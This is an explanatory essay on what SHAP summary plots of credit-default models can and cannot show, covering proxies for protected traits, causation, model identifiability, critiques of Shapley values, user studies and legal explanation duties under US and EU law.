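Readers often draw more conclusions from a SHAP summary plot than it supports, even when the plot is stable and its SHAP values are accurate. Suppose the row for card utilisation in a default model runs neatly from blue on the left to red on the right, and the row for ethnic group is flat. A reader might make any of the following claims, but each needs evidence from outside the plot.

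| Claim | What the reader needs besides the plot |
|---|---|
| The model gives credit to utilisation | The type of SHAP value, the background sample and the scale of the output |
| Changing utilisation would change the output | New predictions for the same applicants with only utilisation changed |
| Utilisation explains one applicant's refusal | That applicant's own SHAP values, a comparison group and the lender's cutoff |
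| High utilisation causes default | An experiment, or defensible assumptions about cause and effect |
| The model does not discriminate | Data on ethnic group, and a comparison of decisions and errors between groups |

The claim about credit is the closest to what the plot shows. With interventional SHAP, a nonzero SHAP value for utilisation proves that the model responds to utilisation for at least one combination of inputs, though real applicants may not have that combination. With conditional SHAP, it doesn't prove this, because a feature the model ignores can get credit through its correlation with features the model uses.

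The claim about change can fail in a model with only one feature. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a score equal to 2 − (*x* − 1)², where *x* is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average score is 0, so a person with *x* = 1 has a score of 2 and a SHAP value of 2. Because their above-average *x* has a positive SHAP value, they may conclude that a higher *x* would raise the score further. But 2 is the highest possible score, and *x* = 2 would lower it to 1. A dependence plot would show this peak. In a model with interactions, even that plot can mislead, as the heart disease example showed, so the safe test is to change the applicant's data and run the model again.

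### From the model to the causes of default

A model can predict well from a feature that has no effect on repayment. Suppose card utilisation has no effect on default, and 10% of borrowers lose their jobs. Of those who lose their jobs, 30% default and 80% have high utilisation. Among the other borrowers, 5% default and 20% have high utilisation.

A lender with no data on job losses will still find that 12.7% of borrowers with high utilisation default, compared with 5.7% of the rest. An accurate model will use this difference, so the red dots in the utilisation row will be 0.88 log-odds to the right of the blue ones. If the lender helped customers pay down their cards, the customers' predicted risk would fall, but just as many of them would default.

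The plot would look the same if high utilisation did cause the extra defaults, because the model would have learned from the same figures. To tell the two cases apart, the lender could offer the help to a random half of its customers and compare default rates. Without an experiment, it would need data on the likely common causes and an argument that it had not missed any.

### Discrimination and proxies

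A lending model can still treat groups differently when it leaves out a legally protected trait, such as ethnic group or sex, or when the trait's SHAP values are all close to zero, because other features can act as proxies for the trait. The classic case is redlining, in which US lenders refused loans in whole neighbourhoods, many of them Black.

Suppose a model adds 1 to the log-odds of default for applicants from a certain district and ignores ethnic group. If 20% of ethnic group A and 70% of ethnic group B live in the district, the average output is 0.5 higher for group B.

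In an interventional plot, every dot in the row for ethnic group is at zero. In a conditional plot, the dots are at −0.125 for group A and +0.125 for group B, so the row shows a gap of 0.25, half the real gap. The other half appears in the district row, because SHAP splits the information the two features share. If the lender leaves ethnic group out of the plot, nothing in it shows who lives in the district.

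Kumar and colleagues describe a disagreement over whether a feature should get credit for this kind of indirect influence. Merrick and Taly consider it paradoxical to credit a feature that cannot change the output. Adler and colleagues hold that one can measure a feature's information by trying to predict that feature from the others. Their approach is more useful for finding proxies. If an analyst can predict ethnic group from the remaining features, the model has access to that information, whatever the summary plot looks like.

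A model can have access to a trait without using it, so the analyst also has to compare refusal rates and errors between the groups. A difference in refusal rates may reflect a real difference in default rates. Whether it is acceptable is then a legal and ethical question that analysts cannot settle with any attribution method. Developers can also manipulate explanations to make a discriminatory model look fair.

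### Two rules behind one plot

Models with different rules can have identical summary plots, so a reader cannot always work out a model's rules from its plot. Suppose half of all applicants have a late payment, half have high utilisation, and the two are independent. Suppose also that the lender refuses anyone whose model output is above 0.

| Applicant has | Output of model A | Output of model B | SHAP value of late payment, model A | SHAP value of late payment, model B |
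|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Late payment only | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| High utilisation only | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.25 | −0.75 |
| Neither | −1.5 | −2.5 | −0.75 | −1.25 |

Model A refuses the quarter of applicants who have both problems, while Model B refuses the three quarters who have at least one. Yet in both plots the late payment row has red dots at 0.75 and 1.25 and blue dots at −0.75 and −1.25, with a quarter of the applicants at each position. The utilisation row looks the same, and both models have a base value of 0.

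The underlying table of SHAP values would distinguish the models, but the plot doesn't show which dots belong to the same applicant. Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that summary plots can hide interactions, particularly when a feature's effects are skewed or form two clusters, as they do here.

Thresholds are hard to recover because a reader can't get exact feature values from a colour scale. The plot also doesn't show the cutoff that turns a score into a refusal.

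Even an applicant's exact SHAP values leave most of the model's behaviour undetermined. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) shows this by counting equations and unknowns. With *d* features, the SHAP values give *d* equations. Once the prediction is known, the unknowns are the model's average outputs when only some or none of the features are known, and there are 2^*d* − 1 of these. A model with three features has 3 equations for 7 unknowns, and a model with 20 features has 20 equations for 1,048,575 unknowns. Many combinations of averages fit the same SHAP values, and many models fit each combination.

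### How far SHAP values narrow down the model

Günther and colleagues turn this concern into a formal test in the 2025 paper. Suppose a reader knows only that a model belongs to a certain class, such as all decision trees with at most three levels of splits. The prediction for one applicant rules out every model in the class that gives a different prediction. The applicant's SHAP values then rule out those with different SHAP values. The explanation is informative if this second step leaves a class that is less able to fit random labels. The measure of that ability is the Rademacher complexity,

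$$\mathrm{E}\Bigl[\,\sup_{g\in\mathcal C}\ \frac{s_1\,g(z_1)+\dots+s_n\,g(z_n)}{n}\Bigr]$$

Here $z_1,\dots,z_n$ are randomly drawn cases, and each label $s_i$ is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The supremum, written sup, picks out the model $g$ in the class $\mathcal C$ whose outputs match the labels best. A very flexible class can match almost any labels, so its complexity is high.

SHAP values fail the test for decision trees of unlimited depth. An applicant's interventional SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for cases that share at least one feature value with the applicant. If the features are continuous, a randomly drawn case almost never shares an exact value. A deep enough tree can put a tiny leaf around each of the random cases and give it any label without changing the applicant's SHAP values. Those values therefore give no information about how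 the model treats the other cases.

The same holds for additive models whose terms are trees of unlimited depth. This is more surprising, because SHAP recovers each term of an additive model exactly, apart from a constant. But it does so only at the applicant's own values. If the curve can jump anywhere, we can't infer the effect of being 41.4 years old from the effect of being exactly 41.3.

SHAP values pass the test for trees of limited depth if the sample of random cases is large enough. Together with the prediction, they give the model's average output. A tree with few leaves can't fit every possible set of labels and also have that average, so the SHAP values rule out some of the trees that would otherwise fit.

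A lender's model is usually closer to the favourable case. Developers limit the depth and number of trees, and many credit features, such as a late payment on file, have only a few values, which thousands of applicants share. The proof for deep trees does not cover such features. But passing the test means only that the complexity falls, perhaps very slightly. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet say how much information an explanation carries, or how much a user would need.

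They also discuss the objection that a local explanation is only meant to give the reasons for one decision, not reveal the whole model. They reply that SHAP runs the model on many other inputs, so its results must reflect the model's behaviour on those inputs. They add that nobody can judge an explanation method without comparing its explanations for different cases. This reply is persuasive for summary plots, whose purpose is to support general statements about a model.

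A summary plot contains thousands of explanations, but Günther and colleagues argue that uninformative explanations remain uninformative together, however many there are. Readers fill the gaps by assuming that the model treats similar applicants similarly. This assumption is often reasonable, but the plot can't confirm it. The 2025 paper therefore asks providers to state that the model is simple or that its explanations are stable for similar cases, which is the kind of information the explanation cards supply.

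### Credit for features that cannot affect the decision

Another objection is that SHAP assigns importance to features that could not have affected a particular decision. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses a small yes-or-no model that can easily be restated as a lending example. The model predicts default if an applicant with a credit card has missed a card payment, or if an applicant without one has missed a phone bill. All combinations of the three features are equally common.

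Suppose the model predicts no default for an applicant who has a card, has never missed a card payment and has missed a phone bill. The card and the clean card record guarantee this prediction, so the phone bill is irrelevant. Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. A set is minimal if removing any feature would lose the guarantee.

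If the output is 1 for default and 0 for no default, the SHAP values are −0.25 for having a card, −0.375 for the clean card record and +0.125 for the missed phone bill. The phone bill has a positive value because SHAP averages over different orders of revealing the features, including those that reveal the phone bill before the card. At that point the applicant might have no card, so a missed phone bill raises the expected output.

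Huang and Marques-Silva also found the opposite error, relevant features with a value of zero. Later that year, in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they proved that yes-or-no functions with such problems exist for any number of features above two or three. The problem therefore isn't confined to tiny models, but the proof doesn't show how often it occurs in models that lenders train. A follow-up, *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), lists the lack of practical examples and the existence of other definitions of Shapley values among the likely criticisms.

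Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) point out in *Beyond Shapley Values* that the properties that single out Shapley's formula concern only how to divide the credit among features. They don't justify using the model's average output as the value of a set of known features, and no way of dividing the credit can correct a bad choice of value.

The critics agree. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) keeps Shapley's formula but gives a set of features the value 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. In the lending example, a set has the value 1 only if it contains both the card and the card record. The card and the card record each get 0.5 and the phone bill gets 0, as the critics want. However, the new scores can never be negative, because knowing more features can't remove a guarantee. A plot of them would not show whether a feature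 counted for or against an applicant.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, compare the two kinds of score on 11 datasets, with 50 test cases from each tabular dataset and 20 from a set of handwritten digits. They use rank-biased overlap, the measure from Alonso and Carbó's simulations, to measure how far the two rankings of the top five features agree. The average agreement ranged from 0 for the digits to 0.84 for the iris flower dataset, and from 0.05 to 0.43 for boosted-tree models such as XGBoost.

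They conclude that the rankings are essentially uncorrelated, and that researchers should reassess the main findings of the many papers that rely on SHAP. An agreement of 0.84 doesn't fit the first conclusion, and the second goes too far. One score shows which facts were enough to settle a prediction, and the other shows how the output came to differ from the average, so disagreement between them doesn't prove either wrong. It does mean that a dot away from zero isn't evidence that the feature mattered to that applicant's accept-or-reject decision.

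### How people read SHAP plots

Many users are unaware of these limits. Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists working with interpretability tools, including the SHAP package, and surveyed 197. According to Kumar and colleagues, many participants misunderstood what a SHAP analysis represents but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment.

Kumar and colleagues relate this to Passi and Jackson's 2018 fieldwork with a company's data science team. Project managers judged a model useful as soon as they saw that some of its most important features matched their business intuition. When other features did not match, a data scientist told them that models can reveal things people may not know or fully understand, so both expected and unexpected features counted in the model's favour. This is dangerous because the directions in the Lending Club plot also looked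 sensible, even though it included leaked variables. Kumar and colleagues also cite a 2019 experiment by Weerts and colleagues, which found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct.

More recent work suggests that the format matters. *CHiRPE* (2026) asked clinical experts to rate several ways of presenting SHAP values for a clinical text model. The experts rated all the new formats above the usual bar plots and heatmaps of individual words, and gave the highest ratings to plots that grouped the words by symptom and came with a written summary. The differences between formats were statistically significant (p < 0.001). The most common theme in 20 written comments was a preference for combining graphs with text, which six mentioned. But these are opinions about clarity, and people can misread an explanation they find clear.

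Trust is an equally poor guide. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested explanations of biased models, including two SHAP plots of single predictions and plots that show how the output changes with one feature. It found that greater comprehension went with lower trust. This is desirable when a model is biased, because people who understand the model have good reason to trust it less. A lender that chose the plot its customers trusted most could therefore pick one that hid the model's faults.

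*The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked experts what explanations should provide under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Their views of SHAP plots for single decisions ranged from "somewhat useful" to "uninformative" and "too difficult for me". One participant thought the plots made the model understandable, while two thought they could mislead. Some recommended plain text for ordinary consumers. Another view was that even customers who didn't understand a SHAP plot could use it to contest a decision, because the plot would show them where to ask further questions.

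### Reasons for a single refusal

A lender that refuses an applicant has to explain that decision, but the summary plot describes the whole portfolio. Applicant C from the invented default model has no late payments and a card utilisation of 80%. The predicted risk is 40%, so a lender that refuses everyone above 35% would refuse C. Late payments are in the top row of the plot, but C's SHAP value for them is −0.425, so C's clean record lowered the predicted risk. The reason for the refusal is utilisation, which has a SHAP value of +0.875, and a letter that cited late payments because they are in the top row would give C a false reason.

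In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give specific principal reasons for refusing credit or to tell applicants that they can ask for them. Lenders can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. According to the regulation's official interpretations, the reasons must relate to factors the lender actually scored, and giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. Lenders do not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

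An applicant's own SHAP values can help a lender choose these reasons. Conditional SHAP is risky here because it could produce a reason based on a feature the model never used. Interventional SHAP avoids that problem, but the order of the reasons can change with the comparison group the lender chooses.

The features with the largest SHAP values may also differ from those people regard as the reason for a decision. Kumar and colleagues draw on research showing that people prefer to explain an outcome by causes without which it would not have happened. Suppose a lender refuses applicants who have a low income and a past default on file at either of two credit bureaus. If an applicant has a low income and defaults at both bureaus, removing one default would change nothing, but a higher income would reverse the decision.

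If the three features are independent and each applies to half of all applicants, low income gets a SHAP value of 0.46 and each default gets 0.08. SHAP therefore ranks the decisive feature first in this case. It also gives credit to the two defaults, although correcting only one of them would not help the applicant. Readers cannot tell this from the SHAP values alone.

A counterfactual explanation shows the applicant directly what change would reverse the decision. In an example from Günther and colleagues, a bank advises a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and an account balance of $4,000 to raise the balance to $14,000. If she plans to save $5,000 a year for two years, she is assuming that being two years older won't change the decision and that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough. Either assumption may be false for a complex model, so the explanation also needs information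 about where it stops being valid.

The EU's AI Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 13 requires the provider of such a system to make it transparent enough for the organisations that use it, such as banks, to interpret its output. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation from an organisation that makes a decision based on a high-risk system, if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

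A 2026 amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk systems of this kind, including Article 13, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The right in Article 86 depends on which systems count as high-risk, so applicants may not be able to rely on it before then either.

A summary plot could be a useful part of the information a provider gives a bank under Article 13, if it comes with the type of SHAP value, the background sample and a warning about interactions. It can't meet a bank's duty under Article 86, because it doesn't identify the main elements of any one decision. In the 2025 paper, Günther and colleagues doubt that even an applicant's own SHAP values would be adequate under the Act without further information about the model.
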